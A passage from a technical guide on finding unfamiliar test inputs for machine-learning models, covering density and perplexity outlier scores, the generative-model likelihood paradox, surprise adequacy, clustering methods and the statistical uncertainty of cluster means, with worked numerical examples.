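where *V* is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions (2 on a line, π in a plane). Taking logs gives log *p*(*x*) ≈ log(*k*/(*nV*)) − *d* log *r*. Only *r* differs between test inputs, so sorting them by neighbour distance gives exactly the reverse of sorting them by this density.

With the training points 0, 1 and 2 and k = 2, the second neighbour of the test point 1 is at distance 1, so the density is 2/(3 × 2 × 1) = 0.33 and its log is −1.10. The second neighbour of the test point 5 is at distance 4, so the density is 0.083 and its log is −2.48. The Gaussian kernel ranks the two points in the same order, but their scores are much further apart. As with Cleanlab's exponential, this spacing matters only when the scores are averaged over a cluster.

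The log density of a Gaussian at a point is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so ranking inputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by density under a single Gaussian fitted to the training embeddings. These scores differ mainly in how much they assume about the shape of the data. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares kernel density, a Gaussian mixture, a single Gaussian and a diffusion model (a kind of network best known for generating images) on the same embeddings. Better density estimators were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-200, however, the diffusion model could not beat a single Gaussian, possibly because its training had gone badly.

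### The Gaussian-mixture familiarity score

A Gaussian mixture is a compromise between one Gaussian for all the data and one kernel for every point. It describes the training data as a few overlapping Gaussian clouds:

*p*(**z**) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *g*(**z**; **μ**ᵢ, **Σ**ᵢ)

Here *g* is the Gaussian density, each cloud has its own mean **μ**ᵢ and covariance **Σ**ᵢ, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. The fit doesn't require class labels. For the two classes centred at −10 and +10, where the single mean failed, a mixture of two equal Gaussians with variance 1 gives a log density of −1.6 at 10 and −50.9 at 0, so a point in the empty middle is now an extreme outlier.

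Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Data*, use such a mixture to find samples that a model has not learned well. They pass the training data through the network and record the activations of its penultimate layer. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and keep only the leading ones (50 in their experiment) to make the computation manageable and reduce the scatter typical of long vectors. They fit the mixture to the shortened vectors. A new sample goes through the same network and reduction, and its familiarity score is its log-likelihood under the mixture. Apple's Angler tool also selects sentences by a familiarity score.

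Hopkins and colleagues trained a model to classify how people held a phone while typing, using motion-sensor data from 1,455 sessions by 33 people. They inspected the 0.1% of samples with the lowest familiarity. Many were badly distorted, but others were valid recordings from people whom the data represented poorly. Samples from an Asian woman with small hands and a large phone were as unfamiliar as extremely noisy ones. When they deleted the least familiar samples automatically, they lost both kinds, and later models improved less than when a person chose the noisy samples to delete. The score can't distinguish a broken recording from a rare kind of user, so an auditor needs to look at the inputs before deciding what a low score means.

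They also replaced some of the most familiar training data with new data resembling the least familiar. Accuracy rose in groups where it had been low and fell somewhat in groups where it had been high. Part of this pattern may be chance, because groups that do unusually badly in one training run tend to do better in the next. But the pattern is consistent with their observation that the models did worse where much of the data was unfamiliar.

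### Perplexity, a language model's own density score

A language model can score text without a separate density estimate, because it already assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Adding up the logs of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole text. Longer texts get lower totals simply because they have more tokens, so the usual score divides by the length *T*:

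perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)]

A sentence with high perplexity counts as an outlier. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to a sentence's three tokens, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were chosen from four equally likely ones.

The reference set is the text the language model was trained on. An auditor who scores medical sentences with a general-purpose model learns how unusual they are on the web, not in the translation system's training set. A language model trained on the English side of that set would be more suitable. The translation system's own probabilities for its Spanish output can't replace this score, because they measure confidence in the translation rather than familiarity with the English sentence.

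### Foreign images with higher likelihood than familiar ones

Perplexity and kernel density rest on the same expectation, that foreign inputs will have a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can be badly wrong. They studied deep generative models, networks that learn the distribution of their training data and can usually produce new examples from it. One of these, Glow, is a normalising flow. It transforms each image **x** reversibly into a vector **z** with a simple Gaussian density *p*₀, and calculates

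log *p*(**x**) = log *p*₀(**z**) + log |det **J**(**x**)|

The last term, the volume term, measures how much the transformation stretches the space around the image.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then measured its likelihood for new images in bits per dimension. This is the negative log density in base 2 divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. CIFAR-10's own test images averaged 3.464, but photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Since each image has 3,072 values, the gap amounts to about 3,300 bits, or a density ratio of about 2 to the power of 3,300 in favour of the house numbers. Similarly, a model trained on clothing pictures averaged 1.833 on handwritten digits and 2.958 on new clothing pictures. Two other types of generative model showed the same behaviour.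 However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

An auditor who ranked images by this density would therefore have put the house numbers at the bottom of the review list.

### Simplicity and the proposed explanations

The images with surprisingly high likelihood are usually simple. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) scored twelve image collections with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood and random noise the lowest. When they made noise images progressively coarser, the likelihood rose at each step. Across the collections, likelihood fell as the size of the compressed image file grew, with a correlation stronger than −0.9.

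They therefore subtract the compressed size *L*, in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood:

*S*(**x**) = −log₂ *p*(**x**) − *L*(**x**)

A simple image now gets a high outlier score if a general-purpose compressor encodes it in fewer bits than the trained model does. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing various foreign images from CIFAR-10 images, using two generative models, Glow and PixelCNN++. A value below 0.5 means that the foreign images usually get lower outlier scores than the CIFAR-10 images.

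| Foreign images | Glow, likelihood alone | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood alone | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction works very well for the simple collections. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose photographs are similar in complexity to those in CIFAR-10. These photographs are closer to what an auditor is likely to find within one test set.

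Researchers still disagree about why simple images get such high densities. Nalisnick and colleagues first pointed to variance, because the pixel values of house numbers vary less than those of CIFAR-10 and their approximation predicted a higher likelihood for less varied data. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the likelihood of the house numbers dropped below that of CIFAR-10. Variance can't explain this reversal, but complexity might, since even faint noise makes an image much harder to compress.

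*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) analyzes the problem in terms of entropy, a measure of how varied a source is, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on that analysis. The average log density that a model *p* gives to data from a source *q* is −H(*q*) − KL(*q*‖*p*), where H is the entropy of the source and KL measures how far the source diverges from the model. Foreign images can therefore get a high density despite matching the model poorly, if their entropy is low enough. For example, if they have 3,000 bits less entropy than familiar images, their divergence can be up to 3,000 bits greater before their average log density falls below that of the familiar images.

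Another explanation is that samples can be rare where the density is highest. The density of a Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates of variance 1 is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072), because there is so much more volume at that distance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that familiar inputs belong to the region where most samples fall, called the typical set, and not necessarily to the region of highest density. Their test flags inputs whose likelihood is higher or lower than usual, and it caught several of the foreign collections that had previously looked familiar. Serrà and colleagues object that the method is limited to batches of similar inputs, but in an audit a cluster could provide such a batch.

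Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show how a model can give foreign inputs a high density and still almost never generate them. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar data form a flat disc, wide in two directions and thin in one, and the foreign data a needle, wide in only one. If the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 0.0001 in the thin ones, and the needle has a mixture weight of 0.001, the density is about ten times higher at the needle's centre than at the disc's, because the needle fills so little space. But only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input as familiar only if it has a high likelihood and the model's density around it spreads in enough directions.

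These accounts explain how the anomaly is possible, but not why training so regularly produces it. Lu and colleagues found the preference for simple images in several families of network, and even in models trained only on the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest density. When Glow was trained on that one image, its ranking of the test images had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with its original ranking. For iGPT, a model that predicts images pixel by pixel, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.96. PixelCNN++ was an exception, at 0.13. An outlier score is supposed to measure an input against the contents of the training set, but a ranking that barely changes when nearly the whole training set is removed carries little information about those contents. Lu and colleagues consider the cause an open problem. They also report that language models give a high likelihood to repetitive strings with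 little meaning, so low perplexity does not prove that a text resembles the training data.

### Densities of embeddings

Most of this evidence concerns densities over raw pixels, whereas audits usually estimate the density of embeddings. The difference matters because a Gaussian mixture fitted to embeddings has no volume term. Lu and colleagues found that Glow's ranking of CIFAR-10 images by total density had a correlation of 0.998 with the volume term and only 0.59 with the density of the transformed vector. The mixture could still show the anomaly, since Nalisnick and colleagues also saw it in flows whose volume term was the same for every image.

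Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, provide more direct evidence. They tested a flow on 47 tables of data and on ten collections of image and text embeddings. On the tables, it had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods (0.86), and the anomaly was rare. On the embeddings, it came first of seven methods in at least eight of the ten collections, but its AUROC was often low on text, with 0.65 on newsgroup posts and 0.50, no better than chance, on film reviews. They attribute the difference from images to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features. Their definition of the anomaly is lenient. They count it only if most other methods beat the flow by a clear margin, so a data set on which every method fails doesn't count. Even so, the results suggest that the pixel-level anomaly is not a good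 reason to reject density scores on embeddings.

Even a perfectly estimated density has a subtler problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that density depends on the coordinates in which the data are written. Suppose a quantity *x* has the density *e*⁻ˣ. Its density is 0.90 at 0.1 and 0.37 at 1, so the second point is more of an outlier. If an auditor records log *x* instead, the densities of the same two points are 0.09 and 0.37, and the order reverses. Taking logs loses no information, but it spreads out the small values, and density falls wherever a transformation spreads points apart. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable reversible transformation can produce any ranking, so a density score always assumes that distances in the chosen embedding are meaningful.

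### Why density on a two-dimensional map can mislead

Auditors often draw embeddings as a two-dimensional map. Like the logarithm, this changes the coordinates, but it also discards information, so the empty parts of the map are not necessarily the thinly covered parts of the training set.

Suppose the training embeddings have three independent coordinates with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1. Principal component analysis keeps the first two. A test input at (0, 0, 8) is eight standard deviations from the mean along the third coordinate, but it appears at the centre of the map, where the density is highest. Keeping 50 components, as Hopkins and colleagues did, reduces the risk of missing such an input but doesn't remove it.

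Non-linear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep close neighbours together, cause a different distortion. t-SNE sets a separate neighbourhood width for each point, so it tends to expand dense groups and shrink sparse ones. A well-covered subject and a poorly covered one can then look equally dense. If the auditor maps the training and test inputs together, a hundred similar test inputs that lie far from any training data may appear as a dense cluster. Maps are still useful for browsing the data. Mahmood and colleagues used a UMAP plot to show that two image collections were separable, but they fitted their density models to the original ten-dimensional vectors.

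### Unusual for the predicted class

An input can be ordinary for the training set as a whole but unusual for the class that the model assigns to it. For example, a photograph that looks like a typical dog is suspicious if the model classifies it as a cat. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, define two scores that measure this kind of unusualness. Both compare the input's activations in some layer with those of training inputs that the model puts in the same class, so neither requires labels.

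The likelihood form, LSA, is the negative log of a kernel density estimate. If the model predicts class *c* for an input *x*, and *f* with subscript *c* is the density estimated from the training inputs it also assigns to *c*, then

LSA(*x*) = −log *f*_c(*x*)

The distance form, DSA, is a ratio. Let *a* be the training input closest to *x* among those with the same predicted class, and let *b* be the training input closest to *a* among those with any other predicted class. Then

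DSA(*x*) = distance(*x*, *a*) / distance(*a*, *b*)

Suppose the model assigns training points at 0, 1 and 2 to class A, training points at 6 and 7 to class B, and a test point at 2.4 to class A. The nearest class A training point is 2, at a distance of 0.4, and the nearest class B point to 2 is 6, at a distance of 4. The DSA is 0.4/4 = 0.1, which is low. If the model assigns a test point at 5 to class A, the nearest class A training point is still 2, at a distance of 3, and the DSA is 3/4 = 0.75. If the model assigned the same test point to class B instead, the DSA would be 1/4 = 0.25.

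The likelihood form gives a similar result. With a bandwidth of 1, the density at 5 from class A alone is the one calculated earlier, so the LSA is 6.49. With all five training points, the negative log density would be only 2.81, because the class B points are near 5.

DSA also differs from an ordinary outlier score in that it mixes unfamiliarity with closeness to another class. A test point at −4 that the model assigns to class A is 4 units from its nearest training point, while the point at 5 is only 1 unit from its nearest training point. But the DSA at −4 is 4/6 = 0.67, slightly less than the 0.75 at 5, because the class A training point nearest to −4 lies further from class B. Kim and colleagues intended this, as they consider inputs near a class boundary more valuable for testing. Where two classes lie close together, the denominator is small, so even fairly ordinary inputs can get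 high scores.

DSA requires classes, so it does not apply to a translation system or to a model that predicts a steering angle. LSA can use the whole training set in such cases, which makes it a plain density score. *MetaSel* (2025), a paper on choosing test inputs for fine-tuned models, also lists a form based on the Mahalanobis distance. It explains that models are supposed to be more likely to make wrong predictions on inputs with low likelihood, and Kim and colleagues found lower accuracy on more surprising test images.

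The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of formula. Kim and colleagues used LSA to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network fail. On their CIFAR-10 network, the better layer depended on the kind of alteration. For one kind, the AUROC was 0.93 after the first pooling layer (a stage that shrinks the image) and 0.63 after the third. For another, it was 0.79 after the first and almost 1 after the third.

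Computing time is a problem too, as it is with the neighbour search. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) cut it by up to 97% with a more efficient program, and they propose using only part of the training set to reduce it further. One of their sampling methods keeps the least surprising training inputs of each class, to prevent noisy examples from making odd test inputs look normal. This could be a poor choice for an audit, because it would also remove rare but valid training examples, such as the ten dialysis sentences.

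Weiss and colleagues also found that the scores can change considerably when the same network is retrained, since each run starts from different random values and produces different activations. If retraining is practical, an auditor can score the test set with two or three separately trained copies of the network and give more weight to inputs that rank high in all of them.

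## Grouping test inputs and averaging their scores

Once every test input has an outlier score, the auditor has to turn thousands of scores into a short, ranked list of groups. Clustering algorithms can divide the same test set in many ways, and a group that the algorithm doesn't form can't appear in the list.

### K-means and the number of clusters

In k-means, the auditor chooses the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm picks that many starting centres, assigns every input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. This reduces the sum of squared distances between the inputs and their centres. The algorithm assigns every input to a cluster, even if the input fits poorly there.

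Small groups can disappear in this process. *Hearing Lips in Noise*, a 2023 paper on speech recognition, describes the "uniform effect", in which k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so the centre of a small group drifts into the territory of a large one. Suppose 1,000 ordinary sentences are spread along a line with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ten unusual sentences sit together at 6, and the auditor asks for two clusters. Keeping the ordinary and unusual sentences apart gives a sum of squared distances of about 1,000. Cutting the ordinary sentences roughly in half and adding the ten to the nearer half gives about 620, so k-means favours that division. The ten then make up about 2% of their cluster and barely affect its average score. If the unusual sentences were at 10 instead, keeping them apart would give the lowest sum, because any cut through the middle of the ordinary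 sentences would give a sum of at least 1,170.

A single sentence can take up a whole cluster if it lies far enough from the others. Blanchard, Jaffe and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering*, studied this problem for data whose extreme values make the variance infinite. In their simplest example, the correct centres are −2 and 2, but k-means keeps returning to solutions with one centre near 0 and the other at an extreme value, however much data they add. They conclude that one extremely small cluster can make all the clusters meaningless, but that moderately small ones can be discarded and the rest kept. Dividing embeddings by their length rules out infinite variance, since two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. A cluster with one or two members is still a warning sign, and the auditor can set those inputs aside and run k-means again.

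Asking for more clusters helps preserve small groups. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives an example with three groups of unequal size. K-means grouped the points wrongly when it was set to three clusters, the true number, but not when it was set to six. The paper recommends starting with too many clusters and merging some afterwards, and it mentions a suggestion to use one cluster for every four inputs. A test set of 10,000 sentences would then have 2,500 clusters, each far too small for a reliable average unless the auditor merged them.

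Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, used much larger clusters to find redundant questions in a test set about mobile-network standards. They divided 109,043 questions into 100 clusters, averaging about 1,090 questions each. The mean silhouette score, which compares an input's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest one, was 0.67, where 1 is the best possible value. The clusters were well separated on average, but 5.2% of the questions (about 5,700) lay more than 1.2 from their cluster's centre. Song and colleagues regard these as unique or borderline cases. In an audit, k-means would still include these questions' scores in the cluster averages.

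To choose the number of clusters, an auditor can reasonably start from the size of the smallest group they want to find. If a group of 300 medical sentences matters in a test set of 10,000, ten clusters are probably too few, and fifty or a hundred would be safer.

### Agglomerative clustering and unassigned inputs

Agglomerative clustering starts with every input in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. This produces a tree, which the auditor can cut at a chosen number of clusters or a chosen distance. If a cluster looks mixed, the auditor can split it at the next branch down without rerunning the clustering.

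The definition of "closest" affects the cluster sizes. *Clustering*, a guide from the open-source machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a "rich get richer" tendency that leads to uneven sizes. This is worst with single linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their nearest members. Ward's method, which merges the pair that adds least to the sum of squared distances, gives the most even sizes. But like k-means, it can lose small groups, because putting ten sentences in a large cluster adds little to the sum.

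Density-based methods such as DBSCAN and HDBSCAN group inputs in tightly packed regions and leave the rest unassigned. The auditor doesn't set the number of clusters. DBSCAN uses one neighbourhood size for the whole data set, while HDBSCAN allows clusters of different densities. HDBSCAN's two main settings are the minimum cluster size and *min_samples*. Raising *min_samples* generally leaves more inputs unassigned.

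The documentation of hdbscan, an open-source implementation, shows the effect of these settings on a set of handwritten digits. With both set to 60, the algorithm found only two clusters and left most of the digits unassigned. Lowering *min_samples* to 15 recovered some of the lost clusters, and lowering it to 1 left far fewer digits unassigned. A large unassigned share may therefore come from the settings rather than the data. The algorithm may also return one large cluster and a few small outlying ones, a result that hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes to data that essentially form a single mass.

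*One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI systems that write doctors' notes, used HDBSCAN to cluster descriptions of 618 verified problems rather than test inputs. With a minimum cluster size of 10 and a *min_samples* of 3, HDBSCAN produced 17 clusters and left 55 descriptions, about 9%, unassigned.

Test inputs that aren't assigned to any cluster may include the strongest outliers. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, compare two data sets to show how much outliers can differ. The outliers in one are malignant cancer cases, which lie far from each other, while those in the other are satellite images of diseased trees, which lie very close together. Scattered outliers like the cancer cases may never form a cluster, so an auditor who reviews only clusters would miss them.

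Cleanlab's check for underperforming groups runs DBSCAN and drops the inputs not assigned to any cluster, along with clusters of fewer than five members. It then averages the model's probability for the recorded label in each remaining cluster and compares this with the average over all of them. The check therefore requires labels and doesn't measure unfamiliarity. An auditor who copies this design for outlier scores should rank the unassigned inputs individually and list the highest ones next to the groups. Pooling the unassigned inputs into one group would give a high average for sentences that may have nothing in common.

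An unassigned input may still resemble the training data. The clustering compares test sentences with one another, so the only test sentence about tooth extraction may go unassigned even if the training set contains hundreds like it.

### Clustering before or after selecting the outliers

An auditor can cluster the whole test set and rank the clusters by mean score, or keep only the highest-scoring inputs and cluster those, as Angler does.

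Clustering all the inputs first can dilute an unusual group's average score. Suppose the 300 medical sentences share a cluster with 700 ordinary ones. If the medical sentences average 2 and the others 0, the cluster's mean is 0.6, and a cluster of mildly unusual sentences with a mean of 0.8 would rank above it. Selecting the high-scoring inputs before clustering would remove most of the ordinary sentences and make the medical ones much easier to see.

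However, selecting high-scoring inputs before clustering can remove a whole group that lies just below the cut-off. Suppose the auditor keeps the 500 highest-scoring sentences out of 10,000, and the lowest score among them is 1.8. If 400 football sentences score between 1.2 and 1.6, the auditor drops them all, although their average of about 1.4 might have put them near the top of a ranking of clusters.

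Selecting only high-scoring sentences also hides how common high scores are within a subject. Forty high-scoring sentences about insurance could be all the insurance sentences in the test set or 2% of two thousand. For this reason, *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (2017) keeps the normal points in the calculation and looks for groups with many anomalies but few normal points. An auditor can do something similar by counting the unselected sentences in the same region as each group.

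Group means are also too high to compare with ordinary ones if the auditor first selected the inputs for their high scores. If scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top 5% average 2.06, so even the sentences selected from an ordinary subject will have a high mean. After selection, a group's size and its share of all the sentences on that subject are more informative than its mean.

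Clustering takes little effort compared with human review, so an auditor can do it twice. They can first cluster the whole test set and rank the clusters, then separately cluster the high-scoring inputs that lie outside the top clusters.

### Why the test inputs must stay out of the reference set

Whichever order the auditor chooses, the scores should compare test inputs with the training set alone. Scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* explains that methods for finding outliers within a single collection assume that outliers lie in low-density regions, so these methods can't treat a dense cluster as outlying. A dense cluster of test inputs can still be outlying relative to the training set if the training set has few inputs in that region.

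Suppose the test set contains fifty sentences about a new parking app. They are about 0.1 apart, and the nearest training sentence is 0.9 away. With the training set as the reference and k = 10, each has a nearest-neighbour score of at least 0.9. If the auditor adds the test set to the reference, the ten nearest neighbours of each parking sentence are other parking sentences, and its score drops to about 0.1. This effect is called masking, which *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) describes as similar anomalies concealing each other's presence by forming a cluster.

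Raising k solves the problem only if k is at least as large as the group, which here means 50. Talagala, Hyndman and Smith-Miles (2019), in *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data*, found a related weakness in an earlier algorithm, HDoutliers. HDoutliers first gathers very close points into tiny clusters, then looks for clusters that are far from their nearest neighbour. This works for a single isolated cluster, but if the unusual points form two tiny clusters side by side, each is the other's nearest neighbour and neither stands out. Talagala and colleagues reduce this problem by using distances to several neighbours instead of one.

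Scores based on a mean and a covariance matrix have a similar problem. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019) explains that a cluster of outliers can pull both estimates towards itself. For example, suppose there are 1,000 training inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and 200 new test inputs with mean 10 and variance 1. The centre of the new group is 10 standard deviations from the mean of the training data. If the auditor fits the mean and variance to all 1,200 inputs, the mean becomes 1.67 and the standard deviation 3.86, so the same point is only 2.16 standard deviations away. A Gaussian mixture fitted to all the inputs could hide the group completely, because one of its components could fit the group.

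Software defaults can cause this mistake. By default, scikit-learn's local outlier factor scores only the data the auditor fitted it on. To score new inputs against a training set, the auditor has to turn on the *novelty* option.

An outside auditor without access to the training data can only look for groups that are unusual within the test set. *McCatch* (Sánchez Vinces, Cordeiro and Faloutsos, 2024) describes a method for finding tight groups of outliers in a single collection. It gives each group a single score based on the shortest distance between any of its members and an ordinary point, and on the group's size, with smaller groups scoring higher. In a log of 222,000 network connections, it found a group of 30 confirmed attacks. Scoring smaller groups higher makes sense for finding attacks or fraud, but less so for an audit. If the training data contain nothing about the parking app,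 300 sentences about it are as unfamiliar as 30, and they matter more because users send them more often.

The clustering can include training data without harm. *TopoMap* (2025) clusters training and test inputs together. An auditor can then count the training inputs in each cluster as a rough check on coverage, but the outlier scores still have to use only the training set as their reference.

### Sampling error in a group mean

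A group mean score is exact for the test inputs in the cluster. It becomes an estimate when the auditor uses it to judge a whole kind of input, such as all the medical sentences that users might send. The size of the cluster then matters. If the scores within it have standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the mean of *n* inputs is

standard error = *s* / √*n*

The table shows three clusters on a scale where the average test input scores 0 and the standard deviation within each cluster is 1. The lower 95% bound is the mean minus 1.96 standard errors.

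| Inputs in the cluster | Group mean score | Standard error | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The cluster of eight has the highest mean, but the cluster of sixty ranks first by the lower bound. Although the larger cluster has a lower mean, there is much better evidence that its mean is high.

The calculation favors the small cluster because it treats the standard deviation as known. An auditor who estimated it from the cluster's eight inputs would have to use 2.36 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the estimate were 1, the lower bound would be 0.26, and the small cluster would rank last. The formula also assumes the inputs are independent. Eight sentences from the same leaflet are likely to have similar scores, so they give less information about medical sentences in general than eight sentences from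 different leaflets.

### Why the top of a ranking is exaggerated

When an auditor ranks many clusters by mean outlier score, the observed means of the top clusters are usually higher than their true means. A cluster can rank high because its inputs are unfamiliar, because its sample happened to contain some unusually high scores, or both. Selecting the highest means therefore favours clusters whose sample means came out too high by chance.

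If a hundred clusters each contain eight inputs, and the scores in every cluster follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the hundred observed means will be about 0.89 on average. With sixty inputs in each cluster, it will be about 0.32. So when clusters differ in size, the small ones tend to rank near the top or bottom.

The lower 95% bound doesn't fully correct for this, because the auditor looks at many bounds at once. If a hundred clusters have a true mean of 0, two or three will have a lower bound above 0 by chance. To keep the chance of any such error at about 2.5%, the auditor can subtract 3.48 standard errors from each mean instead of 1.96. If the three clusters in the table were among a hundred, their lower bounds would then be 0.23, 0.45 and −0.13. The cluster of sixty still ranks first, but the cluster of eight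 no longer has a clearly high mean.

Shrinkage is a less drastic correction. It moves each group mean towards the overall mean, by a larger fraction when the cluster is small:

shrunken mean = *m* + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²/*n*)] · (group mean − *m*)

Here *m* is the overall mean and *τ* is the standard deviation of the clusters' true means. With *m* = 0 and *τ* = 0.5, the means of the three clusters become 0.40, 0.84 and 0.73. The largest cluster's mean hardly changes, while the smallest cluster's mean falls by a third and drops to second place.

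The auditor has to estimate *τ*. A simple method is to take the variance of the observed group means and subtract their average squared standard error. If these are 0.375 and 0.125, *τ*² is 0.25 and *τ* is 0.5. The estimate can affect the ranking. With *τ* = 1, the two smaller clusters would have shrunken means of 0.89 and 0.98, and the cluster of eight would stay first. A drawback of shrinkage is that it lowers the means of small groups that really are very unfamiliar, as well as those that were high by chance.

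The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula for the standard error. The auditor draws sixty scores at random from a cluster of sixty, putting each one back before the next draw, and computes their mean. They repeat this a thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. The method also works for medians and percentiles. The auditor can also resample every cluster and rank them again each time to see how often a cluster stays in the top five. If many sentences come from the same documents, it is better to draw whole documents. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow for very small clusters, because a resample of eight inputs can contain only those eight scores.

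A minimum cluster size is the simplest safeguard. Cleanlab requires five inputs and *One note in three* required ten. With a standard deviation of 1, those sizes give standard errors of 0.45 and 0.32, which are too large for ranking clusters whose means differ by a few tenths. A standard error of 0.2 requires 25 inputs. The auditor can put smaller clusters with high means on a separate list instead of discarding them, since a reviewer can read eight sentences in a few minutes.

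### What the mean hides

Two clusters of any size can have the same mean score but very different contents. Each cluster in the next table has a hundred inputs and a mean score of 0.6.

| Scores in the cluster | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Share above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 10 at 6 and 90 at 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 10% |
| 3 at 20 and 97 at 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3% |

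In the cluster where a hundred inputs score 0.6, the whole subject is slightly unfamiliar. The ten inputs that score 6 may be a distinct group that the algorithm failed to separate from ninety ordinary sentences. The three that score 20 could be damaged files.

The median is useful when a few damaged files would otherwise push an ordinary cluster up the ranking. But it doesn't reflect anything that affects fewer than half of the inputs, so it would also miss the ten inputs with scores of 6. The 95th percentile finds those ten but misses the three with scores of 20. In a cluster of eight, it depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores.

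The share above a threshold is easier to interpret. The usual threshold is one that 95% of held-out familiar inputs score below, so about 5% of a familiar cluster should score above it. A share of 30% means that high scores are six times as common as expected. But the share is also unreliable for small clusters. In a familiar cluster of eight inputs, there is a 34% chance that at least one exceeds the threshold, and a single one makes the share 12.5%. The share depends on the choice of threshold too. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 0.5 would move the cluster whose inputs all score 0.6 from the lowest share in the table to the highest, 100%.

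Unlike the mean, medians, percentiles and shares also keep the clusters in essentially the same order when the auditor takes logs or squares of the distances, as long as the auditor converts the threshold too.

A bootstrap interval can show that a cluster is uneven. For the ten inputs at 6 and ninety at 0, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.30 to 0.96. For the hundred inputs at 0.6, every resample has a mean of exactly 0.6. But a wide interval doesn't show how the scores are distributed. Steinbuss and Böhm similarly point out that variance is a crude description of outliers that form two tight clusters far apart. A histogram of the scores would show such a gap if the two clusters also had different scores.

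For most audits, it makes sense to rank clusters by a shrunken mean or a lower bound and to show next to it the share of inputs that score above a threshold. If a large cluster has a low mean but an unusually high share of these inputs, the auditor can split it and score the parts separately.

A cluster may also mix inputs the model handles well with inputs it fails on. In *CASPER*, a method for retesting language-model systems after a change, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) compared two standard clustering methods with a search that also used the recorded successes and failures. The search produced groups in which the system performed much more consistently, with similar or better coherence. Because the search needs those records, an auditor without labels can't run it.

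### Repeating the clustering with new seeds and embeddings

K-means can give different clusters on each run because the result depends on the starting centres. If the ten unusual sentences are at 10, a poor start can split the ordinary sentences into two clusters, even though separating the ordinary sentences from the unusual ones would give a lower sum of squared distances. scikit-learn therefore recommends several runs from different starting points. The auditor can keep the run with the lowest sum, but should also check whether the high-outlier groups appear in the other runs.

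The adjusted Rand index is a common measure of agreement between two clusterings. It is based on how often a pair of inputs is together in both clusterings or apart in both, with a correction for chance, so 1 means identical clusterings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The index can be high even if one clustering splits up a small but important group that the other keeps together. Twenty clusters of 500 sentences contain about 2.5 million pairs, while a cluster of sixty contains only 1,770, so splitting up that cluster would hardly change the index.

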